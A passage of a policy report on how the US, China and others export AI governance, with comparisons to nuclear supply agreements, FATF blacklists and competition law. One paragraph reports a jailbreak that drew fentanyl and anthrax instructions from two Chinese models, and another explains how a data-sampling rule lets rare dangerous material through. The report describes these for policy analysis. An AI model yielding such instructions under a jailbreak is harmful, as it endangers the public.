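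The clauses on digital services and source code spare American firms possible costs, and an industry lobby group wants more of them. The exports programme goes further and gives companies official help with sales. The clauses may also benefit the recipient countries. A ban on forced disclosure of source code may prevent leaks that would help criminals, and a country that discriminates against the most secure product may leave its people less safe.

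The Malaysian agreement provides for cooperation on cybersecurity, and every package in the exports programme includes a security layer. These measures address a risk to the recipient, since criminals using AI can attack a bank in Kuala Lumpur as easily as one in New York. Neither the agreement nor the programme covers biased decisions, police surveillance or fraud with cloned voices. The agreement would allow Malaysia to write rules on all of these, provided that the rules didn't discriminate or require routine access to companies' models. Its main effect on safety may be to discourage rules that Malaysia hasn't yet considered, which makes the loss hard to observe.

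Recipients could amend the trade texts a little. Malaysia's footnote and the narrower Bangladeshi clause suggest real negotiation, but all ten agreements kept the common core. Technology buyers have more freedom. They can compare 33 packages, commission a smaller one for a single deal, or buy elsewhere. But they can't bring a Chinese-owned local partner into an American package, even if that partner already runs their networks.

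The two kinds of export differ most in what happens to a country that refuses. A country that turns down a technology package forgoes a new benefit, so the package is an offer. A country that turned down a trade agreement in 2025 faced a tariff that hadn't existed a year earlier, so signing one is weak evidence that a country liked the digital clauses. Chip access is somewhere between the two, because Washington can tighten a licence rule on a country that already depends on American supplies.

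The November chip rule imposed the same licence requirement on countries that had reached agreements with Washington and countries that had not. Malaysia and Indonesia had concluded reciprocal trade agreements. Singapore had no such agreement but had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule's publication. Thailand and Brazil had done neither. In this rough comparison, agreeing with Washington brought no visible advantage on licence requirements. The United States may have favoured some of these countries in ways the rule doesn't show, such as quicker licences, and its officials may have judged all five by the risk of smuggling. But a government that accepts American terms in the hope of secure access to chips should ask for that access in writing.

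## Export through training, standards and a new organisation: China

China offers other governments training, affordable technology and membership of a new organisation, along with principles so general that few governments would object to them. Its offers come without the tariff threat that backed the American agreements, and its main proposals don't require anyone to copy a Chinese statute. The rules that Chinese companies follow at home are much more specific, so whether China exports its AI governance depends on whether the term means the general principles or the domestic rules.

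### Texts for diplomats and rules for developers

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for Europeans who track Chinese standards, highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in the deployment of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations.

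In 2024 China issued a plan to build AI capacity in developing countries. The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the subject that year, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors, according to Capital FM's *The Great China-US Divide*. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 added laboratories, safety assessments and datasets.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Cyberspace Administration of China released in September 2025, is a catalogue of risks for use inside China, including loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. But it also has a foreign audience. According to an official commentary quoted by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, the framework will win international trust, "laying the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026)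 note in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the framework also lists threats to "social stability" and "ideological safety" as risks, and suggests that people filter out inappropriate outputs.

| Text | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Sovereignty, AI as a public good, a central role for the UN | Nobody |
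| Capacity-building plan (2024) | Help for developing countries | Nobody |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Laboratories, safety assessments, datasets | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | A catalogue of risks and principles | Nobody directly |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | "Core socialist values", registration before launch | Companies that offer models to the Chinese public |
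| TC260-003 | Filtering of training data, scoring of outputs | Chinese developers |

TC260-003 is a security standard from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. As Wong and Fedasiuk describe it, a developer samples 4,000 items from each body of training data and blacklists the source if more than 5% of them (200 items) contain "illegal and negative" information. The sample is large enough that a source with 4% forbidden material will almost always pass and one with 6% will almost always fail.

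The sampling rule works poorly for material that is rare but very dangerous. If one document in 10,000 explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, there would be about a two-thirds chance that the sample contained none of these documents, and the source would pass even if the sample contained several. The rule is better suited to keeping a broad class of writing out of a model than to protecting against engineered epidemics. Other parts of the standard might do more about weapons, since they govern how models answer sensitive questions and require developers to suspend users who keep trying to provoke forbidden answers.

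### The diplomatic texts travel further than the domestic rules

Governments have readily endorsed the diplomatic texts. In September 2025 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia, welcomed the capacity-building plan and the UN resolution, as GMT8 Press (2025) reported. But welcoming a plan takes a government almost no effort, and none of these endorsements required a member to change its law.

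There is much less evidence that other countries are copying China's domestic rules. Wong and Fedasiuk warn about the consequences if more markets adopted data audits and algorithm registries like China's, but they name no country that has copied the sampling rule. Kenya, Ethiopia and Brazil helped to found the new organisation in Shanghai, yet their AI bills resemble the EU's law. This shows that a government can want China's help with AI without modelling its law on China's, but the bills predate the organisation, so they can't show how membership will affect later ones.

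Domestic rules can also spread through products, and many Chinese developers release open-weight models. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. They also report that the political slant remains when researchers remove the basic filters and run the models on their own machines. This is de facto adoption, as with European rules, because the developer has built compliance into the weights.

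A foreign user can retrain an open model, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed one. A ministry with good engineers could therefore remove much of the slant, but a school that downloads the model for history lessons probably won't.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete offer to other governments is an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that it had 38 signatories by August. SESEC lists only 37, with sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No G7 member is on the list, and China is the only signatory that hosts frontier developers.

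Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a developer, test a model before release or penalise a member. Binding principles would go far beyond its mandate to align and coordinate, but Magliveras thinks it could one day produce them, and that the UN would find it hard not to refer to them.

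A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members, but the correct figure is 14, because two-thirds of a 20-member quorum is 13.3. If all 38 signatories join, the quorum will be 26, and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision if nobody abstains. If all 38 vote, passing a decision would take 26 votes and blocking one would take 13. China has no veto, so the other members could outvote it.

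China may have more influence at the start. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and the Council then has to settle its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and the scale of contributions. Countries that ratify late may find these already decided. Magliveras imagines an organisation of three in which two members form a quorum and one vote is enough to pass a decision. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, so this could happen only if the other member present abstained, but his general worry is reasonable.

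China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organisation (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but this is probably a confusion with the Russian decree, which it dates to the same day. No third ratification was known by early December.

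WAICO's members will pay according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also take their level of development into account. WAICO can earn revenue from projects and accept money from companies, individuals, other governments and international organisations, provided that the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. If members' dues are small, a few large donors could pay for most of the work, and Chinese technology companies would be obvious candidates. The published accounts will therefore be better evidence of WAICO's independence than its voting rules.

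Xi made his other promises in the speech that opened the Shanghai conference, and they don't depend on WAICO. The 5,000 training places amount to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, notes that the total includes seminars. Even if WAICO's other 37 signatories took all the places, each would get about 27 a year. That is enough to reach most of the officials who work on AI in a small country, but it would do little for a country's general skills.

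Xi also promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Mazu could save lives in a flood, but it is unrelated to AI regulation.

Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), suspects that WAICO so far mostly brings together work that China already did with individual countries. She thinks it may help Beijing less by writing principles than by providing a standing group of supporters at the UN and new openings for Chinese products.

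### Proposals to standards bodies, and joint standards with Laos and Cambodia

Technical standards could carry more detail abroad than any declaration. Chinese authorities reported filing 505 proposals in 2025 with the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, the two main bodies for product standards. Chinese institutions also tried to lead work on 285 international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk, who give the figures, say many of the 505 proposals concerned AI and the internet but do not give a number. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether the figures reflect technical strength or an effort to maximise volume.

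A proposal becomes a standard only if other countries' experts accept it. Büthe and Mattli found that timely information and a united position matter, and a centrally directed system may be good at supplying both. To find out whether China has gained influence this way, one would count the Chinese AI proposals that became standards and then the foreign regulators and purchasing offices that use those standards.

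China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and has begun to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It is not clear from the announcements what is being exported. A shared standard for Khmer or Lao language data would help two countries that most developers neglect, while a shared version of the TC260-003 rule would bring in China's view of which writing is harmful. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said in Shanghai that the country had a draft AI strategy and new cybersecurity laws on the way. If those laws contain provisions otherwise found only in Chinese law, the case that China is exporting its governance framework will be much stronger.

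### Does infrastructure carry rules with it?

Wong and Fedasiuk consider infrastructure the most important channel. They write that since 2017, Chinese state and private firms have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries, from telecom networks to "smart city" surveillance. A government may then adopt Chinese-style rules out of convenience, because the products are cheap, Chinese consultants advise the ministry, and Huawei built the equipment in its data centre. Later Chinese products then fit those rules too.

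The legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz named the best-known version of this idea in their 2021 article "The Beijing Effect". They describe a push from Chinese companies that supply the infrastructure and a pull from governments that seek it out and imitate China's approach to data, because those governments want control over the data on their territory and hope to develop faster. Their main case is Pakistan. They were partly arguing against the view that China simply exports authoritarianism along with its equipment. The name echoes the Brussels effect, in which the EU gains influence because foreigners want to sell to Europe, but China's influence comes from foreign demand for what it sells.

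Whose interests the export serves depends partly on whether supply or demand drives adoption. If supply drives it, a country that bought Chinese equipment for its price may end up with a law it never wanted. If demand drives it, the government already wanted tight control of information and would have looked for the tools somewhere. Both would produce the same pattern, with Chinese equipment and Chinese-style law in the same places.

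*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The same bias did not appear in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. These governments seem to buy the technology when they feel threatened. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but they may not have caused it, because a government that has decided to suppress protest will probably both buy cameras and weaken its courts. The study did not measure whether buyers went on to pass Chinese-style laws.

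To test that, a researcher could compare similar countries that bought from Chinese suppliers and from others, starting before the purchase, and look in their later laws for distinctively Chinese provisions, such as a limit on "negative" training data. Labels on AI-made content wouldn't count, because the EU requires them too. The best cases would be countries that chose Chinese equipment only because it was cheaper, since their choice of supplier would be weak evidence of their politics. Wong and Fedasiuk make no such comparison. They say that countries "may be more likely" to adopt Chinese-style regulation, and Blablová, who also expects norms to spread with infrastructure and models more than with documents, says only that they might. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence so far shows only that China sells a lot of equipment, not that these sales influence the buyers' laws.

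### Do Chinese companies gain?

Wong and Fedasiuk, who work at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, argue openly from the American interest. They say that if other countries adopt rules like China's, Chinese products will already comply, while an American developer will have three bad choices: build a separate model for a market that may be too small to justify the cost, leave the market to Chinese competitors, or censor its model and take the blame at home. Google faced a similar choice in China, which it entered in 2006 with a censored search engine and left in 2010. It dropped a plan to return in 2018 after its employees protested.

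This is the same advantage that European manufacturers would get from the spread of European tests. The argument is sound if other countries adopt the rules, but that step has the least evidence behind it. The argument also measures harm by lost American sales. A country that requires labels on AI-made video may inconvenience an American company but still protect its own voters from forgeries. Censorship, by contrast, harms residents as well as the company.

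Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also writes in the CEIAS collection, doubts that market share will make Chinese developers rich. Developers cannot charge much for a model whose weights anyone can download, and fierce competition in China pushes prices down further. She considers open models a coherent strategy for national influence but a poor one for profit. Exporting them may therefore serve the Chinese state but not the companies that do the exporting.

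### What the members say they want

The governments that joined WAICO gave their own reasons, and few mentioned Chinese law. Hun Manet asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's government wanted shared experience, more capacity and a smaller technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, and its president offered to host a regional office. Russia hoped to promote its products abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

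At WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, Iran called for affordable access to models and computing power and proposed a department for AI ethics. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, reports that some members received the proposal well. At the same meeting, an Iranian diplomat condemned the military use of AI, a subject the agreement excludes.

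Members also want a say. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Public statements at a summit are weak evidence of motive, since guests won't say they came to please the host. But the requests are specific, and these countries plainly lack what they are asking for. Some help is already arriving. Capital FM's article, an opinion piece friendly to China, describes a programme by UNESCO and a Chinese coding company that has trained more than 1,200 Kenyan students. Teaching children to code benefits them without spreading any country's AI law.

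Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, replies that the seat belongs to governments. China's position paper on cyber governance of July 2026 says countries have the right to choose their own path of technological development. Caster thinks this means deference to state control of information in practice. He expects WAICO to make Chinese approaches seem normal by training officials and building networks, after which its members can promote those approaches in more influential bodies. He concedes that China's bid for leadership is still "more aspirational than impactful". A government and its critics can disagree about the same offer because a principle that nobody may interfere with a ministry's policies benefits the ministry but not a journalist it is watching.

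### Chinese concern about frontier risk

Some influential people in China worry about catastrophic risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that began work in February 2025. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Several member institutions test models, and some check whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals. They also test for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

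The association showed few signs of testing anything. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and as of June 2025 its work had not led to binding safety duties for Chinese frontier developers. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts' concern is genuine, and that the government probably backed them mainly to take part in international discussions. A government that joins for prestige can still send people who care about the subject, and they come home with more standing to argue for regulation. In July 2026 Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, but his speech did not place any duties on developers.

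In late 2025 China Media Project used an old jailbreaking trick on two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, and easily obtained instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. OpenAI closed the group's accounts after a single such attempt. The group adds that DeepSeek's own technical papers report a failure rate under such attacks up to three times that of comparable models. The test used only a few prompts on models that are now old, but Blablová also cites studies that found leading Chinese models easier to manipulate than comparable Western ones.

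To show that Chinese regulators enforce political rules but neglect dangerous material, researchers would have to try the same jailbreaks on both kinds of question. The openness that makes China's models attractive to poorer countries also creates a problem that better training only partly solves, because a developer can't monitor, update or withdraw a model that strangers are running on their own computers. In Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open models as valuable for the world. The people who download them get access and capacity, while everyone, including people in China, shares the risk of misuse.

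### The five tests applied to China's exports

China imposes stricter rules on its own developers than anything it asks of foreign governments. These binding rules mostly cover content, registration and labelling, while catastrophic risk appears in frameworks and speeches. The strictness would count strongly in China's favour if it applied to the risks China talks about abroad. In WAICO, China has much the same obligations as Laos, chiefly to pay membership dues.

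WAICO places no burden on companies, but China's domestic rules require Chinese developers to filter their data and register their models. If another country copied those rules, China would gain commercially because its competitors would face new costs, but that gain is so far hypothetical.

Recipient countries most obviously need skills, computing power and models that work in their languages, and China's programme addresses these needs more directly than the AI Act or the American trade clauses do. It offers less help with the harms that people in these countries report. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke in Shanghai about online fraud and human trafficking, and cooperation between police forces could help with both. But nothing in WAICO's stated functions would protect residents from surveillance by their own government, and a framework that lists threats to "ideological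 safety" as a risk could make that surveillance worse.

Members can change what WAICO does in future because they have votes and China has no veto, but they had less room to change its founding text. Kazakhstan put the agreement out for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, which left no time to act on any comments. Recipients have more control over open models than over most imported technology, because those with the skills can alter the models.

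A country that refuses to join WAICO appears to lose little. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, and members can leave on a year's notice. Membership is therefore better evidence of what governments want than a trade agreement signed to escape a tariff. Refusing could become riskier later for a country whose networks, data centres and trained staff all depend on Chinese suppliers. Like a country that runs on American chips, it would have something to lose if it turned down its supplier's requests.

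## How earlier programmes were analysed: nuclear supply, money laundering and competition law

No country has had an imported AI law long enough for anyone to measure its results. But governments have exported rules on other subjects for decades, and scholars have been able to count the laws, treaties and weapons programmes that followed. The United States made reactor sales conditional on inspections. A group of mostly rich governments published lists of countries with weak rules on money laundering. The EU and the United States each promoted its own kind of competition law, much as they now promote different approaches to AI.

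### Reactors in exchange for inspections

American companies can't sell a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel abroad until the US government has concluded a framework agreement with the buyer's country. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the terms, so officials call these "123 agreements". Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for the US Congress, list nine conditions for buyers other than the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Among other things, the buyer must:

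- let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material, wherever it came from;
- use nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose;
- guard the material physically;
- get American consent before it passes the material on, enriches or reprocesses it, or stores plutonium.

The United States can also demand its material and equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement. The consent rule matters because the technology for making reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Enrichment can produce uranium for a bomb, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

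In return, the buyer may seek to buy from American companies, but the agreement doesn't guarantee any sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each export separately. The inspections must continue permanently on anything the buyer has received, even if it never buys from an American company again.

Some experts want Washington to require buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment known as the "Gold Standard". The law doesn't require this. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary counts two partners that had accepted it, the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later Taiwan. The State Department seemed embarrassed by Taiwan's acceptance, and one of its senior officials said she didn't like the term "Gold Standard".

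A buyer with other suppliers can get easier terms. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement that allows the kingdom to enrich uranium and reprocess nuclear waste. It doesn't require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors make intrusive visits at short notice. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that the planned reactors are worth tens of billions of dollars and that the manufacturer Westinghouse is expected to benefit. It also reports that the Saudis have long said they could turn to China or Russia instead.

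The administration kept some safeguards. According to Business Report's *US companies are poised to benefit from Saudi nuclear agreement*, American companies must control any enrichment on Saudi soil and may not hand over the technology. This guards against Saudi Arabia becoming a commercial competitor as well as building a bomb.

US law allows a nuclear agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol, but the president must first report to Congress on how the agreement would advance American security without contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons, and then wait 90 days. Congress received such a report before the Saudi agreement was signed, and Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* treated it as a sign of looser terms. Critics quoted by de Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, fear an arms race in the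 Middle East. The Saudi crown prince has said he doesn't want a nuclear weapon but would build one if Iran did.

Whether the deal makes the region safer depends on what Saudi Arabia would have done without it. If it would have bought Chinese or Russian reactors under weaker conditions, even a lenient American agreement is an improvement. If it would have accepted stricter terms after a few more years of talks, the United States conceded more than it needed to. Both the Saudis and the American companies had reason to encourage the belief that Chinese or Russian reactors were the alternative. The UAE had other suppliers too, and gave its reactor contract to a South Korean company, yet it accepted the Gold Standard. Its agreement also guarantees it terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East, so the concession to Saudi Arabia could allow the UAE to seek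 looser terms.

### Whom suppliers helped, and what the help did

The most direct evidence on motive comes from *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, in which the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers used nuclear help to strengthen their allies and befriend their enemies' enemies. Democracies also used it to support other democracies. He found very little support for the rival explanation based on norms and nonproliferation.

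Nuclear suppliers' choices of partner over fifty years are better evidence of their motives than their speeches. Those choices don't show whether the terms were good, because a supplier can pick a partner for strategic reasons and still insist on inspections.

Fuhrmann also concluded, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), that civilian help made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, which casts doubt on the idea that inspections made the trade safe. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had this effect, because civilian and military programmes need much of the same knowledge and equipment. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

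Countries that receive nuclear help differ from those that don't, which makes the effect of the help hard to isolate. A government that is already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann's own work on suppliers adds to the problem. If suppliers favour states that share their enemies, the recipients will often feel threatened, and threatened states are the most likely to want nuclear weapons. A statistical model can adjust for past conflicts, but adjusting for a government's private fears is much harder.

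*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), published in the same journal, contains replies to Fuhrmann from four scholars and his response. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in separate work that the danger lies in "sensitive" help, such as a bomb design or an enrichment plant. If that is right, a supplier could sell ordinary reactors with little risk as long as it withheld sensitive help. The American conditions on enrichment and reprocessing are based on the same idea.

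The political scientist Nicholas Miller disputes the link on other grounds. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such a programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes other governments more likely to notice a weapons effort and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

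The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann studied assistance and Miller studied energy programmes. A country that received training and a research reactor but never built a power industry would have gained skills without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Still, Miller's result makes it hard to say that nuclear trade in general spread nuclear weapons, and a supplier that stays involved can strengthen the political effects he describes.

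### How the treaty won its members

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 places far heavier obligations on most members than on the five recognised nuclear powers, yet nearly every state joined. Rebecca Davis Gibbons's book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), as summarised in NTI's *Rebecca Davis Gibbons*, attributes this to the US government, which spent decades persuading other countries and, as the most powerful state of the period, had many tools for doing so.

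Almost every state is in the treaty, so membership alone can't show which ones responded to Washington. Gibbons therefore also looked at agreements that strengthen the treaty but that many members have not signed. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, she assembled indicators of each state's commitment for a quantitative part of her research. She found that states affiliated with the US-led order were significantly more committed.

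That correlation could arise without persuasion, because a government that likes American leadership may also like the treaty. The diplomatic history is therefore at least as important as the statistics, because it can show that American pressure or persuasion changed a government's course. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, praises the book's account of how American diplomats manoeuvred day to day to win support.

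*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) gives the Soviet Union a larger role. It argues that the treaty had to be both of the things it is commonly called: a grand bargain, which most states join because they expect to gain, and a cartel, in which the superpowers force everyone else to stay out of the market for bombs.

Suppose that 30 governments could build a bomb and the superpowers could coerce only five of them. The treaty fails unless the other 25 comply willingly, but some of those 25 will comply only if they expect the superpowers to coerce the remaining five. Coercion would also be much less effective if a state under pressure from one superpower could turn to the other for protection, so Washington and Moscow had to cooperate.

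Coe and Vaynman document this cooperation in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found the pattern their theory predicts. Contrary to earlier studies, their theory implies that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers acted out of self-interest, since both had learned from early experience that an ally with its own bomb disrupts an alliance.

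The United States also promotes export controls abroad through the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme, which helps other governments write laws on sensitive goods, set up licensing and train border officers. The programme offers assistance, unlike the clause that obliges Malaysia to follow American export controls. Counting new laws or trained officers is not enough to judge the results of such a programme. Border seizures are also an ambiguous measure, because they can rise when enforcement improves or when smuggling increases.

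Nuclear supply differs from AI in ways that weaken the lesson for chip sales and technology packages. Inspectors can count fuel rods, and the United States can at least demand them back, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier repeated chances to enforce its conditions, while a chip runs for years without further deliveries. The nuclear bargain restrained buyers because they might build bombs, but most companies building frontier AI are in the exporting countries. An exact copy of the bargain would therefore send inspectors to the importing countries and miss most of those companies.

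### The lists that banks read

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. According to Occidental College's *Blacklists, Bankers and Bad Money*, the FATF sets standards in 40 recommendations on how countries should fight illicit finance and evaluates whether they do so. The recommendations call on governments to make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, and to have banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The FATF cannot withhold reactors or threaten tariffs to enforce them.

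FATF publishes the names of countries that fall badly short of its standards. The worst go on what is commonly called the blacklist, and those with less serious failings go on the greylist.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, sets out how a list could change a country's laws:

1. FATF lists the country.
2. Banks and investors abroad conclude that money from it, or lent to it, is riskier than they thought.
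3. They add checks, charge more or stop doing business there.
4. The government changes its laws to get off the list.

The mechanism works only if investors regard FATF as a credible judge and the listed country is competing for their money, so a state that borrows little abroad can ignore the list.

Morse's main statistical evidence is that governments listed by FATF made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted governments. This comparison is hard to interpret because FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have more left to fix, and typically negotiates a reform plan with those on the greylist. Some of the new laws might therefore reflect the plan and the help that came with it more than any pressure from banks.

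In a conference draft, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) question whether blacklisting leads governments to reform through market pressure. Their results confirm earlier findings that cast doubt on this mechanism. Governments might instead respond to embarrassment or peer reviews. Data on capital flows alone won't settle the dispute, though, because a finance minister who fears capital flight may reform before any investors leave.

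If markets enforce the list, a similar list of countries with weak AI rules would need a large industry willing to avoid those countries. If countries comply because of peer review instead, the members of an organisation could get some of the same effect just by inspecting one another.

### Costly rules with little proof that they work

Morse explains why countries pass the laws, and the political scientist Jason Sharman also examined whether they work. Natik's review of Sharman's 2011 book, *The Money Laundry*, says Sharman used several methods to study that question and why small developing states adopted policies that rich ones had designed.

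Sharman found little evidence that anti-money-laundering policies reduce laundering or the crimes behind it, while the costs for small states are clear. They have to fund and staff a financial intelligence unit, and their banks have to check every customer. He attributes the spread of the policies to pressure, including FATF's early blacklists, and to governments copying what respectable countries did. Competition for foreign business also contributed, since no small financial centre wanted to seem more tolerant of laundering than its rivals.

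He also tested the rules by trying to buy anonymous shell companies, which criminals use to hide who owns money. Firms in rich countries, including the United States and Britain, checked his identity less strictly than firms in small tax havens did. So the states that wrote the standard were failing to meet an important part of it while other states were on a blacklist, which makes it harder to believe they thought that part vital.

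Williams (2008) reached a similar conclusion about development agencies, which had said that money-laundering rules help poor countries grow. In a working paper, he reported that it is very hard to find substantial evidence that money laundering harms growth. He thinks Western states were using the agencies for their own aims. The lack of evidence proves less than it might seem to, because launderers try to stay out of statistics, and a rule that deters them leaves little laundering to count. But an agency that tells poor countries to spend money on a rule should have some evidence that the rule helps them.

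In *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems: Putting a Luxury Good to Work*, Sharman and Chaikin (2009) observe that most developing states now have anti-money-laundering laws, which give them access to far more financial information than before. They propose using this information against corruption. Their argument, reflected in the subtitle, is that a poor country had more urgent things to buy than this system, but having paid for it, may as well use it to catch some embezzlers. The proposal's weakness is that embezzlers are often part of the government that controls the records.

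A blacklist for AI would lack much of the power of FATF's, because very few countries have a frontier developer to regulate. FATF's blacklist is a threat to almost every country because their banks need accounts with banks abroad.

### Measuring whose competition law the world copied

Competition law comes closest to the contest over AI. The EU and the United States each promoted its own laws as best practice. European regulators are quicker to intervene against a dominant company, while American law relies more on markets to correct themselves. The number of countries with competition laws has grown from fewer than 30 in the 1980s to more than 130 now, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that dislikes the trend.

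In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) examined whether the EU or the American model had spread more widely. They collected every competition law that 126 countries had passed up to 2010 and recorded whether each country had each of 36 provisions, such as a ban on price fixing or the power to impose prison sentences. They then compared each country's provisions with those of the EU and the United States, year by year.

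Their measure was the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If *a* provisions appear in both laws, *b* only in the EU's, *c* only in the other country's and *d* in neither, then

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

In an invented case, the EU's law contains 20 of the 36 provisions, another country's contains 18, and they share 14. Then *a* = 14, *b* = 6, *c* = 4 and *d* = 12, which gives a phi of about 0.45. The two laws match on 26 provisions (*a* + *d*). Chance alone would produce about 18 matches and a phi of zero.

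| Measure, leaving out EU members | European law | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Average phi when the EU adopted its law (1957), or in 1950 for the American figure | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Average phi in 2010 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Countries whose law was closer to this model in 2010 | 71 | 22 |
| Countries whose law used only this model's distinctive phrases in 2010 | 51% | 10% |

Competition laws clearly resembled the EU's more, but the average similarities are modest, so a typical country's law leaned towards the EU model without copying it. In the invented case, a phi of 0.32 would mean about 24 matching provisions and a phi of 0.17 about 21.

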